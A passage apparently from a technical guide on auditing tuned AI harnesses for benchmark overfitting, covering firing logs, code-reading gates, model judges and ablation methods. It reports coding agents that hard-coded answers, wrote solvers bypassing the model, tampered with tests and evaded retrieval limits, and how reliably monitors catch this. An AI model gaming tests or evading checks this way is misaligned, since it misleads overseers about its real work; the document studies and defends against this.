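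It helps to count each trigger separately in the search set, the held-out set and a sample of real inputs. A trigger that is common only in the search set suggests a question-specific rule. One that is about equally common in the search and held-out sets but rare in real use suggests a benchmark-wide rule. For example, LiveMath's special option is common in both sets, but few mathematicians would write it into their own questions. Someone other than the optimising agent should run the held-out count and keep the results where the agent can't access them.

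Searching for question numbers and stored answers is a much weaker check. *Meta-Harness* searched for task-specific strings, with regexes and by hand, in harnesses tuned and tested on the same 89 tasks. *HarnessNet* (2026) tuned a system on ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household chores. It reports that the final harnesses contain no case numbers or stored action sequences, and that the held-out score rose from 16.5% to 69.7%. Both facts count against memorised answers, but a rule that works across the whole benchmark would pass both checks.

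A text search misses rules that share no text with the benchmark, such as an instruction to look for OfficeQA's units in the line above a table. Agents can also evade one. *Evo-Bench* (2026) has an AI agent read the complete record of every tuning run, because pattern matching alone could not reliably catch agents that got around its retrieval limits.

### Logging when rules fire

The text counts only show where a rule could act, so the developer adds a line to each rule that records the rule's name, the question and the matched text each time the rule acts. The table gives an invented log for the excerpt, with the number of times each word made the function answer.

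| Cue word | 200 search questions | 300 held-out questions | 1,000 real questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| last | 24 | 35 | 60 |
| latest | 9 | 14 | 20 |
| dentist | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| repotted | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The keyword "repotted" fired for one search question and never again. If 1 in 200 real questions contained it, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 would be below 1%, so the keyword is almost certainly useless in practice. The keyword "dentist" is worse because real users mention dentists. If one asks "When did I first see the dentist about my crown?", the function returns the date of the newest appointment.

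The keywords "last" and "latest" match about twice as often in the benchmark as in real use, but that alone doesn't make them wrong. The developer has to read a sample of the 60 real questions containing "last" and count those for which the newest note is the wrong answer, such as "When did I first water the ferns last month?" A rule that matches often isn't necessarily useful either, because the model might have given the same answers without it.

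This kind of log can't cover rules in prompts, because the model applies them without leaving a record. For a prompt rule such as "if the question mentions a holiday, answer from the newest note", the developer can instead count the questions that mention a holiday.

### Finding answers that bypass the model

The last step is to count model calls for each question. In the excerpt, the model is never called when a cue word matches. If no question contains two of the words, this happens on 35 of the 200 search questions. A path without a model call is not always a fault, since the shop program from earlier can look up an order number without one. But each such path should have a reason that would make sense to someone who had never seen the benchmark.

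Counting calls misses a program that calls the model and then ignores its reply. To catch this, the developer can replace the model with a stand-in that chooses at random. If the system still scores well above chance, some of its answers come from the code.

### Why reviewers miss rules

The excerpt's function name and comment describe a general ability to work out a question's time frame. A busy reviewer might trust them and miss that "dentist" has nothing to do with time. Language models that review code make a similar mistake. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested whether they could spot reward hacks, in which an agent earns a high score without doing the intended task. The models often passed a hack because the coding agent had been open about its methods or the user had accepted the result. They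 also tended to dismiss hard-coded values and similar faults as poor engineering.

A reviewer can remove the comments, give the functions neutral names and restate each rule in plain English. Few people would approve the rule in the excerpt once it reads "if the question contains last, latest, repotted or dentist, and there are at most 12 notes, answer with the newest one".

Many rules look reasonable one at a time, as Oak found with the tennis program. A reviewer who sees one edit a day may never ask why the program needs so many exceptions. Listing all the rules on one page, with how often each one fires, makes the pattern easier to see.

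Rules also turn up outside the code. *HarnessCompass* bans task-specific edits in seven kinds of component, including the system prompt, memory, tool descriptions and skills (instruction files that the agent can consult). Its test for every edit is "Would this still help a task from a library I have never seen?" It also forbids prompts that tell the system to write task-specific fixes into its memory while it runs. These fixes are harder to spot because they aren't in any file until the run has begun, so an auditor should check the memory afterwards.

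### The JAMS pilot

A November 2026 study shows how extensive these rules can become when nobody restricts them. In *JAMS*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) worked on decision models, which receive an input and a fixed list of options and give each option a probability. Software can use one to send a request to the right tool or to flag a phishing email. An ordinary language model can do this job if a program gives it the question and converts its output into probabilities. Hu and colleagues had a coding agent improve that program.

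In a pilot, the agent could write any code. It started from LLM2Jev, an existing method that asks the model a separate yes-or-no question about each option. The pilot used eleven tasks, each with its own training and held-out cases, and ran for 13 iterations with each of two small models.

In a task about controlling household devices, each case contained several questions and counted as correct only if every answer was right. The agent wrote a solver of about 250 lines that read the request, the room names and the state of the devices directly from the input. The solver got 96.9% of the held-out cases right. It called the model on only 2 of the 64 cases with one model, and on none with the other. LLM2Jev had made 3,070 calls and solved no cases.

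The agent wrote similar rules for other tasks, including lists of phishing hosts and code that chose a method based on the fields in a clinical-trial record. The average held-out score over the eleven tasks rose from 60.6% to 82.3% with one model and from 62.8% to 83.0% with the other. If each task counts equally, the household solver alone added almost nine points to the average.

Hu and colleagues then ran the programs on JevBench, a benchmark for which the agent had written no rules. No task-specific rule fired on any of its 231 questions. Accuracy still rose by 3.4 and 2.6 points, entirely because of the parts of the programs that called the model. Better use of the model may also explain some of the gain on the eleven tasks.

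A developer who looked only at held-out scores would have kept the solver, since it was more accurate and faster than asking the model. The solver was immediately obvious from the firing log and the count of model calls. It might have been sound in a product that guaranteed this input format, but it was useless to Hu and colleagues, who wanted a procedure that would work on new tasks.

### A gate that runs and reads the code

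For the main search, Hu and colleagues added a gate that every program had to pass before it received a score. The gate first runs the program on questions from five made-up tasks, using a simulated model. Each task has four versions: the original, one with renamed input fields, one with reworded instructions and one with shuffled options. The program runs on each version with two random seeds, which makes 40 runs.

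If a program favours one option without calling the model, it is using a rule of its own. If it picks "blue" when that option is listed first, it should still pick "blue" when it is listed third. The gate also compares the prompts the program sends to the model, after removing the parts that come from the question. If renaming a field changes what is left, the program probably treats some field names specially. These runs check how the program makes a decision, while the rewording tests described earlier check whether the decision is right.

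Made-up tasks can't trigger every surface rule. The diary function would pass if none of the questions contained its four cue words, because it would ask the model every time. In the gate's second part, therefore, a language model from a different family than the coding agent reads the code. It also receives the records of the 40 runs and ten rules the program must follow. It doesn't see the program's score or the agent's reasoning, since either could lead it to excuse a shortcut. A program fails if it breaks even one of the ten rules.

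Before the search, Hu and colleagues tried the gate on the 26 programs from the pilot. The table lists the eight rules that at least one program broke.

| Rule | Programs flagged, out of 26 |
|---|---|
| Don't compute, look up or rule out answers without the model | 26 |
| Don't test the input for keywords or patterns | 26 |
| Include no task vocabulary, such as host names or units | 26 |
| Shorten a list of options only by the model's scores | 26 |
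| Keep prompts neutral about the subject of the task | 24 |
| Don't branch on features that identify a task | 23 |
| Store no training examples or answer tables | 19 |
| Don't decide by cues such as an option's position or length | 16 |

No program broke the other two rules, which forbid carrying information from one question to the next and evading limits on time or model calls.

The gate rejected all 26 programs and accepted three general-purpose programs included as controls. This is good evidence that it catches blatant shortcuts. But all 26 broke the same four rules and came from only two runs, in which later programs probably reused code from earlier ones. The result is little evidence of whether the gate would catch a program with a single odd word in a long list.

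Three controls provide even less evidence about false alarms, because a gate that wrongly rejected 63% of sound programs would still admit all three about 5% of the time. The main search doesn't settle the question either, because the 68 of the agent's 168 attempts that failed a check over 100 iterations include programs that failed basic tests before they reached the gate. The gate did let useful programs through, since the procedure that Hu and colleagues finally selected called the model on every question of six new tasks and beat seven existing methods on average.

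The rules are also stricter than many products need, since the ban on testing the input for patterns would exclude even the regex that finds order numbers. A developer who borrows these rules should add exceptions for formats that the deployment guarantees.

After a rejection, the coding agent received the gate's reasons and could try again, with up to four attempts per iteration. This helps it fix honest mistakes, but it might also teach the agent to write shortcuts that the judge doesn't detect. Hu and colleagues say the gate reduces shortcuts but doesn't eliminate them. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar check after scoring. A second agent reads each program, and the search can't build on any it flags.

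### How well do model judges work?

The most encouraging results come from programming contests. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard problems in folders where they could easily cheat by reading the test cases, copying the expected answers into their programs or editing the test script. It held out up to 30% of each problem's test cases.

Language models then judged the finished programs. On 145 problems with clear specifications, GPT-5 caught every known case of gaming and raised one false alarm. Two older models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, made no errors. On the other nine problems, where the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the instructions, every judge missed at least two cases.

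Held-out tests added little. Fourteen programs passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one, and four of these were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. The held-out tests also missed some programs that didn't solve the problem. Claude Code wrote one program that tried every possibility for very small inputs and printed 0 for all others, with a comment that most large cases "likely have answer 0". On the clear problems, six of its partial solutions like this passed the visible tests, and three of those also passed the held-out tests.

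There are good reasons to doubt that judges would do as well with surface rules. The comparison of judges covered 308 programs, but only 12 were confirmed cases of gaming. People mainly reviewed programs that an automatic method had flagged, so a case that every method missed would have counted as honest.

Contest problems are also unusually easy to judge, because each has an exact specification and the whole solution fits in one file. If a program prints 0 for every large input, a judge can work out that it doesn't solve the problem. A diary assistant has no specification for how it should choose a note, and a list of cue words may be one small part of a system that mostly works. The judge also can't tell that a phrase is peculiar to a benchmark unless it has seen the benchmark. Gabor and colleagues expect larger programs to be harder to judge, and cite another study in which judges were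 much less reliable on SWE-bench than on contest problems.

Newer results are mixed. Deshpande and colleagues built 517 records of coding sessions, 268 of which contained reward hacks meant to be hard to spot. The best judge, GPT-5.2, had an F1 score of 45% when it saw one session at a time and 63% when it could compare several. F1 reflects both missed hacks and false alarms. Judges were much better at noticing changed tests than hacks that depended on the purpose of the work. Surface rules are often hacks of this second kind, because "dentist" in a list looks wrong only to a reader who knows what the list is for. The gain from comparison is another reason to give a reviewer all the rules together.

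Wang, Zhang and Shao tested judges on harness edits, which are closer to what an audit examines. They had a model insert pairs of edits into real edit histories. The two edits in each pair were in the same place and seemed to serve the same purpose, but only one tampered with how the system ran, scored or recorded its results. When told which lines to judge, Claude Opus 5 was right 90.4% of the time. GPT-5.6 Luna was right 89.6% of the time and cost about $3 for all 1,765 cases, compared with $97 for Opus 5. A simple classifier based on words in the code was right 56.2% of the time, little better than guessing.

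Finding the bad lines without a hint was harder. The best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, found 86.7% of them but also flagged 9.3% of the harmless edits. If 10 of 100 edits were bad, it would flag about nine of those and eight harmless ones, so almost half of its flags would be false alarms. Ordinary edits might cause fewer false alarms, because the harmless edits were deliberately similar to the bad ones. But the results may be too optimistic for surface rules, because tampering breaks a definite obligation, such as recording the true score, and a keyword list doesn't.

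An auditor still needs to read the code even when agents can't tamper with the tests. In *hacktrace* (2026), a model judge sorted programming runs by type of cheating. When agents could edit the tests, it found 13,216 runs with test tampering and only 176 in which the program stored answers or treated the visible test inputs as special cases. When the tests were read-only, it found 20,787 runs with such programs. The judge also received the results of an automatic comparison of the test files. An auditor could likewise give a judge the list of strings, the text counts and the firing logs along with the code.

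Before relying on a judge, a developer can test it on their own system by planting known surface rules and a matching set of sound edits. Even if the judge accepts every sound edit, the test needs at least 29 of them to show with 95% confidence that the judge wrongly rejects fewer than one in ten.

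## Measuring what the rules contribute

An audit produces a list of suspicious rules, but any one of them may account for half the improvement or none of it. An ablation measures how much each rule contributes. The developer gives each rule an on/off setting and leaves the rest of the program unchanged. When a rule is off, the program skips it and passes the question to the next step, usually the model.

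### Switching rules off

The developer runs the full system on the search questions, rewordings of them and the held-out questions, then repeats the runs, removing each rule in turn. If removing a rule lowers only the search score, the rule is question-specific. If it lowers the search and held-out scores but not the score on rewordings, the rule is probably benchmark-wide. If it lowers all three, either the rule is useful or the rewordings still contain its trigger. The held-out runs should come after all editing has ended.

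A model's answers vary from run to run, so the developer should also run the unchanged system several times to see how much its score changes. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) ran each version of one harness four times and treated differences below 0.035 as noise. Some parts can't be removed alone. In the paper's ablations, removing the harness's ledger also removed a gate and a checkpoint that depended on it, so the result measures the combined effect of all three.

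It helps to count the answers a change fixes separately from those it breaks, because the two can nearly cancel out in the net score. *TransHarness* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier tuning method, Self-Harness, on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 programming tasks. The tuned harness recovered failures in 13.3% of runs and lost successes in 13.0%, for a net gain of 0.3 points. Some of these changes would also have occurred between two runs of the same harness.

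The right answers that a change breaks matter more as a system improves. If p is the share of answers that were right before the change, r the share of wrong answers it fixes, and q the share of right answers it breaks, the net gain is (1 − p)r − pq. If a system is right 85% of the time, fixing a fifth of its wrong answers gains 3 points, but breaking about 3.5% of its right answers cancels that gain.

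### Rules that hide each other

Removing one rule at a time can miss rules that do the same job. Suppose the diary assistant still has the cue-word function from the audit, which returns the newest note if the question contains "last", "latest" or one of two other words. The step that calls the model also has a filter, which deletes every note but the newest if the question contains "last" or "latest". The table shows the number of right answers.

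| Version | 200 search questions | The same 200, reworded | 300 held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rules on | 170 | 144 | 249 |
| Function off | 169 | 144 | 249 |
| Filter off | 170 | 144 | 249 |
| Both off | 150 | 143 | 221 |

With only the function off, a question containing "last" goes to the model, but the filter has left it just one note. With only the filter off, the function answers before the program calls the model. The single ablations therefore suggest that the two rules together add one correct search answer, but removing both loses 20. If the untuned system got 140 right, that is two-thirds of the gain from tuning. The pair also adds 28 correct held-out answers but only one on the rewordings, which is the pattern of a benchmark-wide rule.

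scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features* shows the same problem in a model that classifies breast tumours with 97% accuracy. Scrambling any one of the model's input measurements lowers accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points, because other measurements carry the same information. The suggested remedy is to group the correlated measurements and keep one from each group.

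A developer can likewise group rules whose triggers match the same questions and switch off each group as a unit. The log has to record every match, even if the rule was never applied. Otherwise the log would omit the filter for every question the function answered.

The standard way to divide credit within a group of rules is the Shapley value, which averages a rule's contribution over every order in which the rules could be added. Adding the function first gains 20 answers and adding it after the filter gains one, so its value is 10.5. Adding the filter first gains 19 answers and adding it after the function gains none, so its value is 9.5. The two values add up to the 20 answers that the pair contributes.

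The number of runs grows quickly, because ten rules have 1,024 combinations. In *SkillShapley*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested every combination of steps in three instruction files for agents, each with 9 to 11 steps. When they removed one step at a time, many steps tied. Removing the steps with the highest Shapley values lowered the success rate faster than removing those ranked highest by the simpler methods. But they ran each combination on only three tasks, so a success rate could take only four values, which made ties much more likely. A developer who plans to replace a whole group of rules doesn't need to divide the credit among them.

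Parts can also interact in less obvious ways. The harness tuned by Xia and colleagues gives an agent advice when certain conditions arise. Giving the advice at the first opportunity instead lowered the score by 3.8 points, and replacing it with fixed corrections lowered the score by 10.9. Making both changes lowered it by 10.0 points, less than the 14.7-point sum of the separate drops.

A part's effect may even change sign depending on which other parts are present. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five common agent parts on HotpotQA with a small model. Adding instructions for structured reasoning to a system with only tools lowered its score from 0.284 to 0.217. Adding them to a system with tools, planning and reflection raised its score from 0.160 to 0.254. However, the reversal may be mostly chance, since the combination that scored 0.254 averaged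 only 0.170 over ten runs.

Even a correct ablation measures a rule's effect only on the test questions. Xia and colleagues write this effect as the share of cases in which the rule acts times its average effect in those cases. In the earlier firing log, the cue words matched 35 of the 200 search questions, so the pair's 10-point effect is 17.5% × 57 points. The cue words matched only 87 of 1,000 real questions. If the rules helped as much per match there, they would add about 5 points, and they would add less if real users more often wrote phrases like "last month".

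### Harness-Delta Attribution

Tuning can also raise a score by making the system use more computing. A harness that asks the model five times and takes the most common answer may gain several points, but the original harness might gain as much if it also asked five times. Harness-Delta Attribution (HDA), published by Ding and colleagues in October 2026, splits a gain into overfitting (O), extra computing (T, for "test-time scaling") and a remainder (G), which may include improvements that carry over to new tasks.

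HDA needs the scores of the starting harness and the tuned harness, plus two comparison systems:

- The scaled harness is the starting harness with as much computing per question as the tuned one. If the tuned harness makes ten times as many model calls, the starting harness tries each question ten times, and a majority vote or another suitable method combines the attempts. If the tuned harness uses no extra computing, the scaled harness is simply the starting harness.
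- The neutralised harness is the tuned harness with its detected shortcuts disabled and everything else left in place.

Writing S for a system's score, the three parts are:

```text
O = S(tuned)       − S(neutralised)
T = S(scaled)      − S(starting)
G = S(neutralised) − S(scaled)
```

When we add the three lines, the neutralised and scaled scores cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The sum is S(tuned) − S(starting), which is the whole gain.

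An AI agent carries out most of the steps, following written instructions. It first tests whether the gain is statistically significant and stops if it isn't. It then proposes how to match the amount of computing and which shortcuts to disable, with the smallest edit that disables each. A person reviews both proposals.

Ding and colleagues report the parts as percentages of the gain. They limit overfitting (O) to between 0% and 100%, limit computing (T) to what O leaves, and assign the rest to the remainder (G). These limits can hide a negative remainder. On CREATE, the benchmark of creative association, one scaled harness outscored the tuned harness. The true remainder is below zero, but the reported split is 0% overfitting, 100% computing and 0% remainder.

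### A patch-size rule on SWE-bench

Meta-Harness, the tuning method whose agent rewrites harness code, raised the score of the small model Qwen3-4B by 27.1 points on 48 search tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Ding and colleagues traced part of this gain to a rule about the size of a patch, the set of code changes meant to fix a bug. If a patch added at least 12 lines, deleted at least 8 or repeated a line three times, the harness sent the model a message saying that the patch was large for a bug fix and should be trimmed.

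The agent inferred these limits from successful and failed attempts on the search tasks. Small patches tend to succeed there, partly because Ding and colleagues chose only tasks that a person could solve within an hour. A larger repair might need 40 new lines, and the warning could lead the model to cut necessary lines.

The tuned harness also used 1.44 times as many model calls as the starting one. To match this, Ding and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of three attempts passed, instead of either of two. This probably overstates the value of extra computing in practice, because a user without the hidden tests wouldn't know which attempt to keep.

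| Part of the gain | Share | Points | Equivalent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting (O) | 23% | 6.2 | 3 |
| Extra computing (T) | 23% | 6.2 | 3 |
| Remainder (G) | 54% | 14.6 | 7 |

The remainder includes a warning, added to the harness, for when a command that should have edited a file changed nothing. The warning would help on almost any programming task.

The last column of the table shows that the split is based on little data. A net difference of three tasks could easily be due to chance, and HDA's significance test applies only to the whole gain. A developer with a few dozen questions should calculate a separate confidence interval for each part with the paired bootstrap described earlier.

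### Where the gains came from

Ding and colleagues applied HDA to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and tuning method. Sixteen used Meta-Harness. Six used SkillOpt, which edits only a file of instructions, and three used AHE, which edits prompts, tools and memory. The gain was significant in 21 cases. In those cases, overfitting accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computing for 14%. Together they accounted for more than half the gain in 14 of the 21.

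The benchmarks differ so much that the overall average is a poor guide to any one of them. The next table averages the published percentages for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Significant gains | Overfitting | Extra computing | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

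ALFWorld and LiveMath supply 13 of the 21 cases, and both have strong regularities to exploit, such as LiveMath's option about a stronger result. If each benchmark counted equally, overfitting would fall to 44% and extra computing would rise to 22%.

CREATE rewards large, varied sets of answers, so calling the model more often helps. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Meta-Harness wrote a harness that makes 20 calls per question. The starting harness, scaled up to make more calls, reproduced 49% of the gain. AHE raised the average number of calls from 1.04 to 2.46 by asking for more answers whenever the model gave fewer than five. Ding and colleagues attribute 75% of that gain to extra computing, but they gave the scaled harness three calls, slightly more than the tuned one used.

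Choosing the final harness by its validation score helped in only 10 of the 16 Meta-Harness runs. On average, it raised scores on SWE-bench Verified and LiveMath, as noted earlier, added 8.0 points on ALFWorld, and slightly lowered scores on CREATE. In 14 of the 16 runs, the chosen harness still gained less on held-out tasks than the best search-set harness had gained on the search tasks. Luck would account for some of that gap, because picking the highest search score favors harnesses that scored well by chance.

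### The ALFWorld controller

The clearest case of overfitting is the 503-line ALFWorld harness that never calls the model. The starting harness, running the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, completed none of the 50 search games, and the tuned one completed them all. It worked roughly like this:

```python
APPLIANCES = {"heat": "microwave", "cool": "fridge", "clean": "sinkbasin"}
PLACES = {"tomato": ["countertop", "diningtable"]}    # and 46 more objects

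item, target = parse_with_regex(task)
search(PLACES[item])                  # go to each likely place in turn
for word, appliance in APPLIANCES.items():
    if word in task:
        use(appliance, item)
put(item, target)
```

If the instruction is to heat a tomato and put it on the dining table, the program uses a regex to extract the object and the destination. It searches the counter and then the table for a tomato, takes it to the microwave because the instruction contains "heat", and carries it to the destination. Other code tracks what the program has seen and breaks out of loops.

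HDA attributed the entire gain to overfitting, so disabling the shortcuts brought the score back to zero. The program's 93.3% score on 120 held-out games did not reveal the overfitting, even though 20 of those games took place in bedrooms, which the search set had excluded, and 75 involved kinds of chore missing from it.

Fixed rules can succeed in ALFWorld because it is regular. It has only six kinds of chore, a program writes the standard instructions from templates, and commands follow a fixed grammar. The benchmark even comes with a hand-coded expert, which *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) used to generate about 1,000 winning games for training.

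*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) provides a ready-made rewording test for this controller, a set of goals written by people. The paper's own agent had learned from the templates, and on these goals its success rate in a visual version of the game fell from 19% to 8% in familiar rooms and from 10% to 3% in new ones. The controller would probably do even worse, because a goal like "Warm up a tomato and leave it on the table" doesn't contain "heat" or fit the templates.

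Whether the controller is a bad result depends on its purpose. *AutoHarness* (2026) treats a program that runs without a model as a worthwhile goal. In that work, a model wrote such programs for 16 single-player games. The programs did better than GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort on three games, worse on five and equally well on eight, at almost no cost per game. The controller is worth keeping if the goal is only to win ALFWorld games, but its score is no evidence of how well a system follows household instructions.

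### How far to trust O and G

Ding and colleagues call O a lower bound on overfitting, because HDA disables only the shortcuts that the agent detects and can separate from the rest of the harness. Overlap lowers O further, because disabling a shortcut changes nothing if an extra attempt or a sound improvement would also solve the question. HDA then attributes the question to computing if the alternative is an extra attempt, and to the remainder if it is a sound improvement.

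But O can also be too high. If a sound part of the harness depends on a shortcut, disabling the shortcut disables that part too, and HDA counts the whole loss as overfitting. In the ALFWorld controller, for example, the code that breaks out of loops is useless without the parser. A developer should check what else stops working before treating O as a minimum.

G is an upper bound on improvement that carries over to new tasks, and the true figure can be far lower. On SWE-bench Verified, Meta-Harness raised Qwen3.6-27B's search score by 8.3 points and Qwen3-Coder-30B's by 12.5. HDA detected no overfitting or extra computing in either case, so G was 100%, but both tuned harnesses did worse than the starting harness on held-out tasks.

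Luck may explain part of this, because HDA leaves in the remainder anything that is neither a shortcut nor extra computing. The two gains equal four and six tasks out of 48. Even if the first harness had fixed four tasks and broken none, a result that good would occur by chance 6% of the time in a coin-toss test. The tuning loop also chose each harness for its high search score, which makes a lucky result more likely.

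HDA can run on any set of questions, so a developer can recalculate the three parts on held-out questions. A lucky gain should mostly disappear there. A benchmark-wide rule would still add to O if somebody had detected it. Otherwise it would add to G, and only a test that changed the wording or layout could reveal it.

The agent and the reviewer must judge whether a rule is a shortcut or knowledge of the task. HDA counts as shortcuts any rule that bypasses the model and any limit fitted to a benchmark's statistics. The patch-size rule fits that description, but many programmers would defend the advice to keep bug fixes small. If the reviewer had accepted the rule as sound, the overfitting share would have fallen from 23% to zero and the remainder would have risen from 54% to 77%, with no change in the code or the scores. A developer can have two people classify disputed rules separately and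 report the split under each classification.

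## Removing rules while keeping the ability

Once a developer knows what a rule contributes, they can delete it, keep it, weaken it or replace it with a component that processes the meaning of the text. Deleting it takes the least work, but many surface rules imitate an ability that users need. For example, people will still ask the diary assistant about the latest event after the check for "last" is removed.

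### Choosing what to do with a rule

The developer can go through four conditions in order and stop at the first that holds:

1. Delete the rule if switching it off does no harm on real and reworded inputs.
2. Keep it if something guarantees the form it reads, such as a file format or another program's documented output.
3. Weaken it to a hint if its trigger is useful evidence and a later step can overrule it.
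4. Otherwise, replace it.

The developer can delete the diary assistant's cue words "repotted" and "dentist". The developer may also be able to delete the whole function, along with the filter that does the same job, because the model already answers every question the function doesn't catch. The cue words matched 87 of 1,000 real questions, so deleting the function and filter would add 87 model calls per 1,000 questions, or about nine cents at a tenth of a cent per call.

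The possible components differ in cost, speed and predictability:

| Component | Cost and delay | Predictability | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Almost none | Same result every time, for a reason anyone can read | Other wordings |
| Embedding comparison | Milliseconds on an ordinary computer | Same result until the embedding model changes | Dates, negation, who did what to whom |
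| Trained classifier | Milliseconds, plus the work of labelling examples | Same result until someone retrains it | New kinds of input |
| Model call | Often a tenth of a cent and a second or more | Can vary between runs and model versions | Cost and delay at high volume |

In MemPal, reranking with Claude Haiku cost about $0.001 and took 3.85 seconds per question. A small model trained to compare a question with a passage can provide much of the same benefit in less time. In tests by the developers of memini, an open-source memory program, such a model raised recall at 5 by 11 points, compared with 15 for a language model. Neither model helped on test sets where the search already found nearly everything.

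### When a rule should stay

A fixed rule works without a network connection and sends no customer data to another company. If its inputs never vary, replacing it with a model call adds expense and a new source of error.

On the household-control task from the JAMS pilot, the rules that the coding agent wrote got 96.9% of the held-out cases right. The procedure that Hu and colleagues finally selected, in which a language model makes every decision, averaged 9.1% across five models. The best existing method reached only 14.1%.

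The all-or-nothing scoring explains part of this, because each case contains about 18 questions (1,156 across 64 cases). If all questions were equally hard and errors were independent, a system that answered 87.5% of the questions correctly would complete only 9% of the cases, and one would need to answer 99.8% correctly to complete 96.9%. Exact rules have a large advantage when many small decisions must all be right. The models were also small, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, and a larger one might do much better.

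A company whose devices always send their state in this format should probably keep the household rules. But it should write down the guarantee next to the code and make the program notice when the guarantee fails. For the shop's order numbers, that might look like this:

```python
match = re.fullmatch(r"KX-\d{6}", order_field)
if match is None:
    log_unexpected_format(order_field)
    return ask_model(message)
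return look_up(match.group())
```

If the shop changes its numbering, the log fills up on the first day. Without the check, the rule might fail unnoticed for months.

### Turning a decision into a hint

MemPalace's keyword overlap is an example of a weak rule. According to *Hybrid Retrieval*, a chapter of an independent book about MemPalace's code, it can cut a conversation's distance from the question by at most 30%. In the chapter's example, a conversation that contains all the question's keywords drops from 0.52 to 0.364 and overtakes one at 0.45 that contains none. But a conversation with every keyword can't overtake one with none if it starts more than about 1.43 times (1/0.70) as far away.

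The same cap would have prevented the earlier mistake with the question about a lamp and the novel "Dune". A 30% cut would have left the conversation about the novel at 0.63, behind the correct conversation at 0.50.

Keyword evidence is often worth keeping in this form. Thoresen, writing for the search company Vespa, compared embedding search alone with combinations of embedding and keyword search. Every embedding model did better with keywords added, and the best combination gained an average of 3 to 5 points on NDCG, the ranking measure used in Turnbull's product search.

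A filter is much riskier than a hint because later steps can't recover what it removes. If a filter drops the right note for 5% of questions, the system can't exceed 95% accuracy however good the model is. On LoCoMo, for example, MemPalace's filter by speaker did slightly worse than plain search. A safer design lets a rule add candidates but never remove any.

Weakening a rule doesn't remove its fit to the benchmark, because the developer still has to choose its weight. According to *Hybrid Retrieval*, keyword weights above 0.40 improved results on a subset of 100 questions but not on the full set of 500. The developer should choose weights on one set of questions and check them on another.

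A model call also does not always beat word matching. In another MemPalace experiment on LoCoMo, Claude Haiku sorted the sessions into topics, and separate calls then chose one or two topics to search for each question. The calls used different terms for the same things, and recall at 5 was 34.2%. The developers kept the topics but chose two by comparing the question's keywords with summaries of the sessions. Recall rose to 71.7%, with no model calls at question time.

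### What a model-driven procedure costs

Hu and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that a system can do without task-specific rules without losing too much performance or speed. They tested their final procedure with five small open models on six tasks that the coding agent had not seen during the main search. The procedure averaged 60.0%, compared with 55.6% for LLM-as-Jev, the best of seven existing methods. It took 20.3 milliseconds per question, about a quarter of LLM-as-Jev's 81.7.

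Much of the improvement came from asking the model better questions. One task requires choosing among 151 possible intents, for which LLM2Jev, the pilot's starting point, needs 151 calls. The new procedure works in two stages:

1. It puts all 151 intents in one prompt and has the model score them, once in each of two orders. It keeps the 20 with the highest scores.
2. It has the model score these 20 in five different orders and averages the results.

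This takes seven calls and raised the score from 71.5% to 80.9%. The first stage filters intents using the model's judgement instead of keywords. For each of the five models, the right intent stayed on the shortlist for at least 98.5% of questions.

Without the 151-intent task, the new procedure's advantage is smaller, with an average of 55.8% compared with 54.8% for LLM-as-Jev. Methods that call the model once are faster, at 8.2 to 15.2 milliseconds per question, but the best of them averaged only 55.2%. All these times were calculated by dividing the total time by the number of questions on a server that handled 64 requests at once, so an individual user would wait longer.

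The comparison also leaves out hand-written rules. It shows that a model can make decisions using few resources, but the developer still has to check that those decisions are accurate enough to replace a particular rule.

### Checking that the model has the ability

A better prompt can only draw out what a model can already do with the information it receives. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) examines whether harness tuning helps a model succeed more often on tasks it could already solve sometimes (elicitation) or solve tasks it could not solve before (expansion). The paper compares single-attempt accuracy with coverage, the share of tasks solved at least once in many attempts.

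On LawBench, where a model predicts the criminal charges in a case, Meta-Harness was used to tune a harness for the open model GPT-OSS-20B. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 18.9% to 44.0%, but the number of test tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts rose only from 53 to 56 out of 100. The 49 tasks solved at least once both before and after tuning account for 21 of the 25 points gained in accuracy. The tuning therefore mostly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes solve.

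Before replacing a rule, the developer can run the model ten times on each of a set of questions that need the ability. If the model is often right, a clearer prompt may be enough. If it is almost never right, the developer probably needs a stronger model, more information in the prompt, or the old rule.

Random guessing can inflate the results of this test. With L equally likely labels, a guesser finds the right one at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − 1/L)^k. For a yes-or-no question and ten attempts, that is 99.9%. The developer should therefore check how often the model is right, not just whether it is right at least once.

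A model can seem unable to answer a question when it only lacks the necessary information. One question in HotpotQA depends on who produced the film *Blow Out*. The untuned harness searched twice with essentially the same question and never found the page about the producer, George Litto, in 128 attempts. The tuned harness used the results of the first search to write the second. With the same model, it found the page in 125 attempts and answered correctly in 122. But this improvement was not typical of the hardest questions, where coverage over 128 attempts rose from 70.7% to at most 73.2%.

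Kim and colleagues also found a surface rule in the LawBench harness, which they had tuned on two other datasets as well. It chose a prompt by counting the labels in the examples:

```python
if average_label_length > 40:
    prompt = anchor_prompt
elif number_of_labels >= 30:
    prompt = catalogue_prompt      # allows several labels
else:
    prompt = plain_prompt
```

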